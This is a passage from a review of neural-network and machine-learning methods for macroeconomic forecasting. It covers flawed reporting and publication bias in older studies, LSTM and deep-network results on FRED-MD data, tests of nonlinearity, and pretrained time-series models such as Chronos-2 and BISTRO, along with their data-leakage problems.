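A reader can check for these faults only if the researchers describe what they did. Kourentzes and Crone found that 57 per cent of papers did not state which measure of error the fitting minimised, 75 per cent left out the settings that control the size of each weight change, and 85 per cent did not discuss early stopping. They thought many of that 85 per cent might not have used it.

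Even when a paper reports everything else, the random starting weights can affect which local minimum training reaches, and therefore whether the network beats a rival model. For Faraway and Chatfield's network with two inputs and two hidden units, the seven local minima gave RMSEs between 17 and 19 thousand passengers over the 12-month test. Six were more accurate than the Box–Jenkins model and one was less so.

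Only ten papers in the Lancaster survey, about 11 per cent, reported several starts, and only one used more than 30, the number that Kourentzes and Crone consider enough for statistical analysis. Publishing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws, helps others to repeat a result, but an exact repetition also requires the same software, random-number generator and type of computer. Kourentzes and Crone therefore prefer to see the spread of errors over many starts. A researcher using different software can expect a similar result if a network beat the benchmark from 45 of 50 starts, but has no such assurance if the paper reported only one start.

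### Unpublished failures

Even a review of flawless papers could mislead if failures go unpublished. Faraway and Chatfield warn that researchers are more likely to publish results in favour of a new method than against it. Prechelt (1997), in *Why We Need an Explicit Forum for Negative Results*, complained that computer science researchers often disguised a failure as a success by not evaluating the method, evaluating it badly, or redefining the problem to fit the solution.

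A modest bias towards publishing favourable results would be enough to produce the success rates in the reviews. If networks have no advantage, about 50 of every 100 comparisons will favour them. If all 50 are published along with 20 of the others, the published success rate is 71 per cent, close to the Lancaster survey's 70 per cent. A real advantage could produce the same figure, so the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

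Kourentzes and Crone noticed that in several papers comparing ordinary backpropagation with new procedures for fitting networks, backpropagation did worse every time. This pattern is hard to explain except by what they point out, that a new procedure is unlikely to be published if it does worse than the established one.

Some successes also go unpublished. Coakley and Brown write that companies with networks in commercial use treat the details as trade secrets. This matters most for financial markets, where a forecaster loses money by revealing a method that works. Forecasters of GDP have less reason to hide success, so publication bias in macroeconomic studies probably mainly favours networks. Open competitions avoid most of this bias because the organisers publish every entrant's score.

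### Badly built networks and false negatives

Defenders of neural networks reply that flawed studies can also understate how well the method forecasts. Hill, O'Connor and Remus removed the seasonal pattern from the M-competition data before fitting their networks, which then beat the traditional methods. Nelson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the seasonal pattern left in, and the networks' accuracy fell significantly. A researcher who had run only the second version could have blamed the networks for errors caused by the way the data were prepared.

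The same defence applies to some of the best-known negative results. Swanson and White chose hidden units with the Schwarz criterion, and Kourentzes and Crone cite Qi and Zhang's finding as a reason to distrust that method. Another method might have produced a network that forecast better. Faraway and Chatfield expected similar objections to their own work, for example that they had left out direct links and extra hidden layers. They answered that such additions create more opportunities to go wrong, and that they already had more than enough choices to make with such short series.

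Poor design may explain why a particular network failed, but if defenders can always blame the builder, the method can't be refuted. A method that works only in expert hands is also less useful to a forecasting office than one that works with default settings. Someone who keeps improving a network until it beats the benchmark on the test set may avoid wrongly rejecting the method, but will probably end up with a false positive, so all such improvements have to be made using the validation data.

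Testing networks on artificial data, as Kock and Teräsvirta did, is a more direct check. If a network cannot recover a known nonlinear relationship from a simulated series of realistic length and noise, its failure on real data shows little about the economy. Only eight of the papers in the Lancaster survey used artificial series.

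## Deep and recurrent networks on large economic datasets

Economists who returned to neural networks after about 2017 had many more data series and much faster computers than the researchers whose studies the reviewers had graded, but their data covered only a slightly longer period. Adding series gives a network more inputs but no more recessions to learn from.

### What had changed

The standard dataset is FRED-MD, which Michael McCracken and Serena Ng assembled and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis updates every month. It contains about 130 monthly US series on output, jobs, housing, orders, money, interest rates, prices and shares, and its vintages go back to August 1999. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, used 134 series over 696 months. That is about 93,000 numbers, but only 696 monthly outcomes for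 any one target.

In 2000, Gonzalez needed about a day to fit one small network. Chi and colleagues used four graphics processors to compare roughly 11,500 combinations of network design, penalty and error measure, refitting every month over a 20-year validation period. To save time, they started each refit from the previous month's weights.

Researchers also had better protection against overfitting. Most now penalise large weights or use dropout, which switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step to keep the forecast from depending too heavily on any one of them. Many also fit the same network from dozens or hundreds of random starting weights and combine the forecasts.

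### The memory cell of a recurrent network

An ordinary recurrent network passes its hidden values through the same weights and the same S-shaped function every month, so the effect of an old input shrinks or grows each time. If the effect halves each month, only 0.02 per cent remains after a year, and the fitting procedure can hardly detect the link. Binner and colleagues suspected this was why their recurrent network forecast inflation poorly four quarters ahead.

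The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reduces the problem by giving each hidden unit a separate memory value, c. Three "gates" control this value. Each gate is a logistic function of a weighted sum, so it lies between 0 and 1 and can act as a multiplier. The weighted sum covers the current month's inputs, the previous month's outputs from all the cells, and a constant. In month t, the modern version of the cell works as follows:

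1. The forget gate, fₜ, sets the share of the old memory cₜ₋₁ that the cell keeps.
2. A hyperbolic tangent turns another weighted sum of the same inputs into a candidate value gₜ between −1 and 1, and the input gate, iₜ, sets how much of it to add.
3. The new memory is cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ.
4. The output gate, oₜ, sets how much of the memory affects the forecast. The cell's output is hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ).

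Suppose a cell's memory is 0.8 after a long expansion, and unemployment benefit claims then jump. If the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate 0.3 and the candidate −0.5, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. With an output gate of 0.6, the cell's output is 0.6 × tanh(0.57), or 0.31. The forecast is usually a weighted sum of the cells' outputs in the latest month.

A forget gate that stays at 0.95 preserves 54 per cent of a memory value after twelve months. If the gate drops to 0.1 in a crisis, the cell discards 90 per cent of the value in a single month. An autoregression applies the same weights to past values in every month, so it cannot adjust in this way.

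This flexibility requires more weights, since each cell needs four sets of them. With r inputs and m cells, the network has 4m(r + m + 1) weights, plus m + 1 to turn the outputs into a forecast. A network with eight cells and 130 inputs has 4,457 weights, compared with 1,057 for an ordinary network with eight hidden units and no direct links.

### Recurrent networks on unemployment, GDP and inflation

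In *Macroeconomic Indicator Forecasting with Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Thomas Cook and Aaron Smalter Hall of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City tested four deep network designs on US unemployment. All four beat the benchmarks at short horizons, but only the encoder-decoder beat them at every horizon up to a year. It uses one recurrent network to summarise the past and another to produce forecasts from that summary. A forecaster working in real time would have had to choose this design before knowing it would perform best.

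Daniel Hopp's *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (2022) compared twelve methods of nowcasting US GDP growth, which means estimating a quarter's growth before the official figure is available. The tests covered the recession of the early 1980s, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 crisis. The two best methods were the LSTM and a Bayesian VAR, which is linear and relies on shrinkage. The linear model did this well even though nonlinearity should matter most in crises.

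Longo, Riccaboni and Rungi (2022), in *A neural network ensemble approach for GDP forecasting*, combined a recurrent network with a factor model whose average growth rate could drift. The combination reduced one-quarter-ahead forecast errors after the 2008–09 crisis and did well in the rebound from the pandemic. But averaging improves most forecasts, as Stock and Watson had found, so we cannot tell from these results how much the network contributed.

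Almosova and Andresen (2023), in *Nonlinear inflation forecasting with recurrent neural networks*, forecast US consumer price inflation with an LSTM that used only past inflation. It was slightly more accurate than an autoregression, an ordinary neural network and a Markov-switching model, but no better than a linear model with seasonal terms, so its lead over the plain autoregression is weak evidence of nonlinearity. The LSTM in Livia Paranhos's *Predicting Inflation with Recurrent Neural Networks* used a large set of indicators as well as past inflation, and did best at long horizons and in uncertain times. The summary values the network computed from the indicators moved closely with the business cycle, much as the factors in a linear factor model do.

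### US GDP on monthly vintages

In *Nowcasting US GDP with artificial neural networks*, Loermann and Maas (2019) used the FRED-MD vintage from the end of the second month of each quarter, which avoided one of the most common faults. They forecast growth in the current quarter and up to four quarters ahead, from the third quarter of 1999 to the third quarter of 2018. They used an ordinary network without memory cells, choosing its inputs by stepwise linear regression and its size by cross-validation. Their final forecast was the most common value among 100 networks with different random starts.

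The benchmarks were a two-factor model of the kind central banks use for nowcasting and the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The table shows the network's error divided by each benchmark's.

| Rival and measure | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model, RMSE | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
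| Factor model, mean absolute error | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Survey, RMSE | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Survey, mean absolute error | 0.88 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.15 |

The network's gains over the factor model are statistically significant at every horizon, though only at the 10 per cent level for the current quarter's RMSE. These gains may come from the network's inputs rather than its hidden units, because Loermann and Maas gave it individual series that they selected afresh each quarter, while the factor model compressed the whole dataset into two factors. The comparison did not include a linear regression on the selected series, which would have separated the two explanations.

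None of the differences from the survey is significant. The network's 23 per cent lead in the current quarter also owes much to a few large misses by the forecasters, who were too pessimistic at the end of the 2008–09 recession. For the first quarter of 2009, they expected GDP to fall by 5.2 per cent, and it fell by 3.3 per cent. Measured by absolute errors, which give such misses less weight, the lead falls to 12 per cent and the survey is more accurate at every longer horizon. The network also had about two more weeks of data, because the survey comes out in the middle of the month.

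Loermann and Maas repeated the exercise, leaving out one group of series at a time. Removing the labour-market series, which the selection procedure had chosen most often, lowered the RMSE for the current quarter from 0.81 to 0.74. Statistical significance in past data was evidently a poor guide to which inputs would improve the network's forecasts. Nobody could have known in 1999 that leaving these series out would work better, so 0.74 is not a fair measure of the method.

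### Measuring each ingredient separately

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) tested which part of a machine-learning method improves the forecast. They started from two linear models, an autoregression and a version that added factors from the 134 series. They then changed one feature at a time: nonlinearity, the type of shrinkage, how the model's settings are chosen, and the error measure minimised in fitting. This produced 46 models.

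Each model forecast industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates, at horizons of 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months. The tests ran from 1980 to 2017, with 456 forecasts for each target and horizon. Every forecast received a score:

score = 1 − (squared error / variance of the target)

If the variance is 1, an error of 0.6 scores 0.64 and an error of 0.5 scores 0.75. The average score over all months is the out-of-sample R². The researchers compared the scores of models that differed in only one feature and forecast the same target for the same month, so a difficult month could not make one feature look worse than another.

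They used two nonlinear methods in the main tests. Kernel ridge regression bases its forecast on past months that resemble the current one. The resemblance between two months with inputs x and x′ is

exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two sets of inputs and σ is a setting that the researchers chose by cross-validation. Two months at a distance of σ have a resemblance of 0.61, and at 3σ it is only 0.01. A formula gives the weights in one step. The other method, a random forest, averages 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts past months into groups by thresholds, such as unemployment above or below 6 per cent, and forecasts the average outcome of the group that the current month falls into.

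Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that nonlinearity, which they called "the true game changer", raised the out-of-sample R² by up to 23 percentage points. The effect was positive and significant at every horizon for industrial production and the interest-rate gap, and in most cases for the other three targets. The gains generally grew with the horizon. They were larger when economic uncertainty was high, credit was tight or housing bubbles burst, but they were also larger in expansions than in recessions.

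The type of nonlinearity mattered when the models used only the target's own past values. Kernel ridge regression then improved forecasts of all five targets, while random forests improved forecasts of industrial production and inflation but worsened those of the other three. When the models also included the factors, the two methods did about equally well except on inflation.

The other ingredients helped less:

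- Adding the large dataset improved accuracy, and more so at long horizons. For housing starts it reduced accuracy over the last 20 years of the test.
- No alternative type of shrinkage beat the factor model on average. Methods that keep a few series and drop the rest lowered the R² by up to 20 points.
- Changing the error measure that the fitting minimises hardly ever helped.

How the settings were chosen had a small effect on forecast accuracy. Choosing them on the most recent 25% of the available data gave worse forecasts than cross-validation, which holds back each fifth of the past data in turn. The difference came mainly from recessions, probably because settings chosen in a calm period suit calm periods. This is relevant to the early networks because Gonzalez and many others chose theirs on a short stretch of recent data.

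Nonlinearity improved forecasts on average, but linear models with shrinkage were the most accurate for industrial production one and three months ahead. The main tests excluded neural networks because repeatedly choosing a network's design would have taken too much computing. A check with ordinary networks supported the finding that nonlinearity helps more at long horizons. The effect of nonlinearity was smaller on Canadian data.

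### The same network with and without its curves

Chi and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a more direct test on nearly the same data. The function in their hidden units returns any positive value unchanged and multiplies any negative value by a slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the function bends sharply at zero. Setting α to 1 makes it a straight line, which makes the whole network linear without changing its inputs, layers or the data it is fitted to.

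They forecast the median and other percentiles of the change in US unemployment one month ahead, using 1980 to 1999 for validation and 2000 to 2024 for testing. For the 95th percentile, the error measure penalises an outcome above the forecast 19 times as heavily as one equally far below it, so the best forecast is the level that the change in unemployment exceeds only 5 per cent of the time.

To compare designs, they measured complexity by how much a model's fitted values vary over the training data. A complexity of 0 means a constant forecast, while 1 means no penalty on the weights and an almost perfect fit to the training data. The table gives the percentage difference between each model's loss in the test period and that of the constant forecast, so a negative figure means the model did better.

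| Percentile and model | Complexity 0.2 | Complexity 0.5 | Complexity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th, network | −6 | +18 | +82 |
| 5th, linear version | −6 | +18 | +73 |
| Median, network | −6 | +3 | +50 |
| Median, linear version | −7 | +2 | +13 |
| 95th, network | −29 | −21 | +30 |
| 95th, linear version | −28 | −24 | +28 |

Shrinkage improves the network's median forecast from 50 per cent worse than a constant forecast to 6 per cent better. At the same low complexity, nonlinearity changes the loss by about one percentage point in either direction. Without shrinkage, nonlinearity makes the median forecast's loss much larger than that of the linear version.

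The dataset was most useful for warning of large rises in unemployment. For the median, neither model's gain over a constant is statistically significant, and a constant is an easy benchmark. Chi and colleagues did not report an autoregression, so their results are better evidence of what the curves add than of how accurate the forecasts are. They also found almost identical forecasts from the two versions for unemployment a year ahead and for industrial production, but showed these results only in charts.

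Bayesian neural networks include shrinkage in the estimation. In *Bayesian Neural Networks for Macroeconomic Analysis*, Niko Hauzenberger and colleagues start from the assumption that most weights are close to zero, which removes unneeded hidden units from the model. They also let the data determine the shape of the nonlinear function. Their networks usually forecast the range of possible outcomes better than other machine-learning methods did. This result does not show that the networks beat a well-specified linear model at forecasting a single value.

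### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree partly because of the forecast horizon. Chi and colleagues mainly forecast one month ahead, the horizon at which Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found the smallest gains, and some losses, from kernel ridge regression. The results still conflict at one year, because nonlinear models did particularly well on unemployment at longer horizons in the earlier study.

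The models also differ in where they apply the nonlinearity. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues first reduced the 134 series to a few factors and then made the forecast a nonlinear function of those factors. The network in the later study had to learn how to combine 130 series and fit the nonlinear relationships at the same time, with at most eight hidden units per layer. Heavy shrinkage may have left it too little flexibility to fit nonlinear relationships that a kernel could find among a few factors.

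A random forest is nonlinear, but it also averages 500 trees, so some of its gain over a linear regression may come from the averaging. Chi and colleagues isolate nonlinearity more cleanly, but for one kind of network and mainly one target, while the broader study covers many more cases. Together, the two studies give good reason to think that shrinkage or factors are necessary with so many series, and that any further gain from nonlinearity depends on the target, the horizon and the method.

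### A road test from 2007 to 2025

*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) compared a deep network with tree models and professional forecasters before and after the pandemic. The network had three layers of 400 hidden units and used dropout and early stopping. The connections between these layers alone required about 320,000 weights, and the first training sample had fewer than 190 quarters.

LGB+, the paper's new method, is a form of boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the previous ones left. At each step, LGB+ also fits a linear regression on a single variable and keeps either the tree or the regression, whichever does better on data held back at that step. The table shows the RMSE of three forecasts relative to an AR(4). The earlier period runs from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019. The later period starts in 2022 for unemployment, GDP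 and industrial production, and in 2021 for the others, and ends in early 2025.

| Target and horizon | Network, earlier | Network, later | LGB+, earlier | LGB+, later | Survey, earlier | Survey, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | 0.94 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.56 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| GDP, 1 quarter | 0.89 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
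| GDP, 4 quarters | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Industrial production, 1 quarter | 0.99 | 1.61 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 0.89 |
| Housing starts, 1 quarter | 1.12 | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 0.99 | 1.29 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 1.59 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.91 | 1.18 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Before the pandemic, the network was usually slightly more accurate than the autoregression for unemployment, GDP and inflation, but none of these gains was significant by the Diebold–Mariano test. It was less accurate for housing starts. In the later period, it was less accurate than the autoregression for most targets at short horizons.

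The appendix includes a ridge regression on the same large dataset, which allows a rough test of whether nonlinearity helps. Before the pandemic, the network had the lower RMSE in ten of the 14 comparisons on the five series in the table, and the ridge regression had the lower RMSE in four. After the pandemic, the network had the lower RMSE in four and the ridge regression in ten. The later period has at most 17 quarters, so the reversal could be due to chance, but it gives little support to the idea that networks are especially useful in unusual times.

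After 2022, many models predicted a recession that did not happen. Interest rates had risen sharply, and indicators such as the production of nondurable materials fell as they had before earlier recessions. Among the models and forecasters compared, only the survey participants did not predict a recession. They were much less successful at forecasting the surge in inflation, where their error one quarter ahead was 59 per cent larger than the autoregression's.

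Adding linear steps to ordinary boosting lowered its RMSE for unemployment one quarter ahead from 0.86 to 0.67 in the earlier period. The main reason is that unemployment depends heavily on its own recent values and on benefit claims, and trees need many splits to reproduce a straight line. Goulet Coulombe also ran simulations to show how this depends on the amount of data, including one in which the true relationship was partly linear and partly curved. With 250 observations and a signal half as strong as the noise, a linear regression had an R² of 0.23, a random forest 0.22 and ordinary boosting 0.19. With 1,000 observations and a signal twice as strong as the noise, the linear regression reached 0.50 and both tree methods 0.59.

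### How much depends on a few extreme months

US unemployment rose by more than ten percentage points between March and April 2020. A forecast of no change had a squared error of over 100 for April, more than the total from 2,500 months with errors of 0.2 points. Whether a test sample includes such a month can therefore determine which model appears more accurate.

The researchers handled the pandemic in different ways. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues ended their test in 2017, and Loermann and Maas ended theirs in 2018. In a separate study, Goulet Coulombe left the pandemic quarters out of both tests. Chi and colleagues kept them and minimised an error measure that does not square large misses. When they minimised squared errors instead, the forecasts became erratic after the outbreak.

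All these tests include the 2008–09 recession, and switching from squared to absolute errors gives some idea of its influence. In the road test's earlier period, the switch lowers the network's gain for GDP one quarter ahead from 11 per cent to 4 and turns a 9 per cent gain for industrial production two quarters ahead into a 4 per cent loss. The gains for inflation two and four quarters ahead barely change, at about 20 and 12 per cent. In the later period, the network's gain for GDP a year ahead falls from 40 per cent to 12, so a few very large errors by the autoregression account for much of the original gain.

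### Trend inflation after the pandemic

In 2021 central banks had to judge whether the rise in inflation would last. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π\**, uses a network to estimate trend inflation, the persistent part that remains when temporary price changes have passed. The standard model of Stock and Watson treats changes in the trend as random shocks. Montes-Galdón, of the European Central Bank, makes them depend on 122 FRED-MD indicators:

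π\*ₜ = θπ\*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − θ)τₜ

Here π\*ₜ is the trend in month t, θ sets how slowly it moves, and τₜ is the network's output for that month's indicators. Suppose θ is 0.95 and the trend is 2 per cent. If the network's output rose to 6 per cent and stayed there, the trend would reach 2.2 per cent after one month and 3.8 per cent after a year. The equation works like a memory cell with a fixed forget gate. Because τₜ depends only on the indicators, economists can trace each movement of the trend to particular groups of indicators.

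Montes-Galdón fitted one version of the trend to current inflation and another to inflation over the following twelve months, then re-estimated both every month from December 2020 to November 2023. Both versions forecast inflation more accurately than the standard model and a no-change forecast, but only about as accurately as an autoregression. In early 2021, the forward-looking version forecast inflation of close to 4 per cent over the next year, while professional forecasters expected 2.2 per cent; actual inflation was 7.3 per cent. The professionals were quicker to anticipate the later fall in inflation.

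A linear version of the model produced a noisier trend and less accurate forecasts of the range of outcomes, which suggests that nonlinearity helped. But the linear version also had only one layer. Chi and colleagues point out that the number of layers changes how a penalty acts even when every layer is linear, so the comparison may partly reflect different shrinkage. The whole test also covers only one inflation surge in one country.

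### Faults that remain

The newer studies have corrected some of the faults that reviewers found. Researchers now report how they divided the data, and most refit their models as time passes. Loermann and Maas combined the results of 100 random starts, and Chi and colleagues checked that different starts gave similar results.

Many studies still use revised data, including the tests by Chi and colleagues, who also ignored the different publication dates of their series. Goulet Coulombe shifted 37 late-published series by a quarter so that the models used only figures already published, but this doesn't account for later revisions. Some comparisons also still give models unequal inputs, as in the one between a network with selected series and a factor model with two factors.

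A newer problem is that many researchers use the same data. Most of the larger studies here rely on FRED-MD or its quarterly counterpart, and their test periods overlap heavily. A design that became popular because it did well on US data around 2008 will probably do well again when another researcher tests it on the same years. An independent test requires new quarters or other countries. The results for Canada and for the years after 2021 were both less favourable to nonlinear models than the original US tests.

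## Pretrained time-series models and language models

Because macroeconomic series are short, some researchers have looked for training data outside economics. A pretrained time-series model is a large network already fitted to a huge collection of series, such as electricity use, road traffic and retail sales. A forecaster can then give it the history of US unemployment and get a forecast without refitting any weights, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. The presentation *Chronos-2* (Guerron, 2026) contrasts this with the older approaches of fitting a separate model to each series or fitting one model to a set of related series.

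### Forecasting a new series with fixed weights

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has built a pretrained model called BISTRO. In the working paper that describes it, Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing BISTRO*, set out how such models differ from ordinary ones. In simplified form:

ordinary model: forecast = f(past values, θ), with θ estimated from the data being forecast

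pretrained model: forecast = g(past values, W), with W estimated in advance from other series

Developers find the weights W by hiding the end of a series, having the network forecast it, and adjusting W to reduce the error. They repeat this on a large number of series until the forecasts stop improving.

Fixed weights can suit many different series because most of these networks are transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT. A transformer computes a score for how relevant each earlier stretch of the data is to the current one, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

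shareⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σₗ exp(scoreₗ)

In a mechanism called attention, the network scores earlier stretches of data and converts the scores into shares, which it uses to average the values those stretches carry. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the network passes 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.37 to its next layer. The weights used to compute the scores are fixed, but the scores depend on the data, so after a sudden rise in inflation the shares can shift towards earlier episodes of rising inflation without refitting. Koyuncu and colleagues compare attention to kernel regression, which also gives more weight to past periods that resemble the present.

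Pretraining could ease the shortage of economic data, because the weights no longer have to be estimated from the short series being forecast. Thirty years of quarterly GDP growth provides only 120 observations, too few to estimate 83 weights reliably, let alone millions, but a pretrained model needs them only as input. Its forecasts may be biased, however, because weights that suit electricity use may not suit inflation.

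There is some evidence that forecasting skill transfers between economies. *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* fitted models to data pooled from many countries. Models fitted without data from the country being forecast achieved about 80 per cent of the improvement that came from using the full dataset.

Transfer from other fields to economics is less certain. Salesforce trained its model Moirai on 27 billion observations, but Koyuncu and colleagues put the share of economic and financial data at roughly 0.1 per cent. When they tested Moirai on macroeconomic series, it forecast poorly and made little use of the related series they supplied. Continuing to train Moirai on BIS data gave better results than training the same design on BIS data alone, so the non-economic series did help, but they were not enough by themselves.

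Newer models make better use of related series. Amazon's Chronos-2, introduced in *Chronos-2* (2025), can take several series as input at once. A later paper, *Chronos-2* (2026), used it to forecast the components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025. The model was about as accurate as standard statistical methods when given only each component's past values, and significantly more accurate when also given the other components.

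### Pretrained models on 120 US series

Andrea Carriero, Davide Pettenuzzo and Shubhranshu Shekhar compared six pretrained models with standard economic models in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, and added newer versions of two of the pretrained models in 2026. They used 120 monthly series from FRED-MD and forecast one to twelve months ahead, from 1985 to 2019. They refitted the standard models every month but did not update the pretrained weights.

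The table gives the median, across all series, of each model's RMSE divided by that of an AR(1). The last column gives the ratio for the series on which the model did worst.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Worst series, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.16 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.10 |
| Small neural network | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.91 |
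| Lag-Llama | 1.015 | 0.997 | 1.002 | 1.009 | 7.27 |
| TimeGPT | 1.077 | 1.044 | 1.025 | 1.063 | 1.53 |
| TimesFM (Google) | 1.014 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.48 |
| Moirai | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 1.001 | 1.44 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.978 | 0.995 | 1.07 |
| Chronos | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 1.09 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 1.10 |

Of the original six, the researchers judged only Moirai, TimesFM and Chronos to be competitive with the AR(1). Those three performed about as well as the Bayesian VAR and the factor model, but were more likely to produce an occasional absurd forecast. Chronos-2 had the lowest median error at every horizon, but its typical error was only 5.5 per cent below the AR(1)'s at one month and 2 per cent below at twelve. An AR(1) uses only one past value, so an autoregression with more lags would have been a harder benchmark.

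The medians hide large differences between types of series. For labour-market series one month ahead, the small neural network had the lowest median ratio, 0.905. It did badly on interest and exchange rates, as did the other nonlinear models except Chronos. The largest gain was in housing, where TimesFM's median ratio at twelve months was 0.555, mainly because it predicted the collapse of 2007–09.

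Training TimesFM and Moirai further on FRED-MD brought only marginal gains. Combining them with an economic model worked better. The researchers fitted a Bayesian VAR, used a pretrained model to forecast the VAR's errors, and added the two results:

combined forecast = VAR forecast + forecast of the VAR's error

At one month, this combination lowered Moirai's median ratio from 0.999 to 0.973, below the VAR's 0.983, and its worst ratio from 1.44 to 1.14. At twelve months it was no better than the VAR alone. The researchers attribute this to how much the models' weaknesses overlapped. At one month the correlation across series between the VAR's ratios and TimesFM's was only 0.07, so the two models rarely did badly on the same series. At six months it was 0.59, which left less for the second model to correct.

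### Crises, New Zealand and the inflation of 2021

Pretrained models might be most useful when an economy enters conditions absent from its recent history. Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang tested this by comparing Chronos-2 with Bayesian VARs on small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD series, as summarised in *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026). Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its lead was largest in crises. Further training on a short macroeconomic sample made it less accurate in most cases, which Guerron-Quintana and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Guerron-Quintana works with the Amazon team that developed Chronos-2.

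Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT on New Zealand, a small economy exposed to commodity prices and natural disasters. They used quarterly figures from 1999 to 2024 to forecast annual growth in GDP and in three broad sectors. They compared the results with those of other models, including a no-change forecast, an ARIMA model and two Reserve Bank of New Zealand models. They report that the pretrained models matched or outperformed classical ones in both calm and volatile periods. All the models became less accurate during sudden shocks, but the pretrained ones regained accuracy faster.

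The comparison with the central bank is slightly uneven because the bank made its forecasts in real time, while the pretrained models received GDP figures from the published series, which may include later revisions. The test also covers only 101 quarters, and annual growth rates in successive quarters overlap, so it contains few independent episodes.

BISTRO is a pretrained time-series model adapted to economics. Koyuncu and colleagues started from Moirai's weights and continued training on 4,925 series from 63 economies. To use quarterly GDP and daily exchange rates in the same network, they converted every series to daily figures by repeating the latest published value until the next one arrived. The network reads these figures in blocks of 32 days. In each training step, the researchers hid between 1.5 and 7 per cent of the blocks at the end of some series, and the network forecast them.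 They left repeated values out of the error, since otherwise the network could score well by copying the last figure.

*BISTRO*, another BIS article, reports that the model correctly predicted that the inflation surge of 2021 would persist, while standard benchmarks forecast a return to the average. The working paper describes training the model on data from 1984 to 2024, except for 1995, 2005, 2015 and the years from 2023, which were held out for testing. If the 2021 forecast used the same split, the training data included the surge.

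A much simpler model could also have forecast high inflation in 2021. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, used an ARMA(1,1), a linear model based on last month's inflation and last month's forecast error. Fitted to the full history up to December 2020, it forecast inflation of around 3.5 per cent for 2021. Monthly inflation averaged an annual rate of 6.93 per cent. Adding the model's errors from 1978–79 raised the forecast to 6.83 per cent, and refitting the model to data from 1973 to 1980 also closed most of the gap. Stevanović argues that a forecaster could have seen by the end of 2020 that supply problems and commodity prices resembled those of the 1970s. The result suggests that a forecaster needed data from the right period more than a complicated model, although choosing that period is much easier in hindsight.

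### Two ways the future gets into the training data

Researchers who fit their own network can set aside a test period, but the developer of a pretrained model has already chosen its training data. Carriero and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage that can result. In the first, which they call temporal contamination, the training data include the outcomes that the model later forecasts. The listed training data for several pretrained models in the FRED-MD comparison, including Moirai, contain many of the series being forecast. It is hard to retrain such a model on data up to 2006 to test whether it would still predict the housing collapse.

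The second kind, revision bias, arises when the training data contain revised figures that forecasters did not have at the time.

To see how much hindsight could matter, *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* gave the economic models the same advantage. It refitted the Bayesian VAR and the factor model on all data up to December 2022, then used the resulting weights to forecast 1985 to 2019. Both models now beat the AR(1) on most series and horizons and clearly beat the pretrained models.

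This probably exaggerates the effect of leakage on a pretrained model. With 120 series and six lags, each equation of the VAR has 721 coefficients, and the full sample has fewer than 770 months, so even with shrinkage the VAR can fit the test period closely, whereas a pretrained model uses the same weights for many thousands of other series. But the pretrained models' typical advantage over the AR(1) is only a few per cent, so a little leakage could explain it.

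### MACROCAST: artificial data and a new fit for every vintage

Carriero and colleagues designed MACROCAST to remove both kinds of leakage. The network has about one million weights, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2. It is a recurrent network rather than a transformer, and carries its memory from month to month by the rule

Hₜ = A(xₜ)Hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)xₜ

Here Hₜ is the memory in month t and xₜ is that month's data. A determines how much of the old memory is kept, and B determines what the new data add to it. Both A and B depend on the data, as the gates of an LSTM do.

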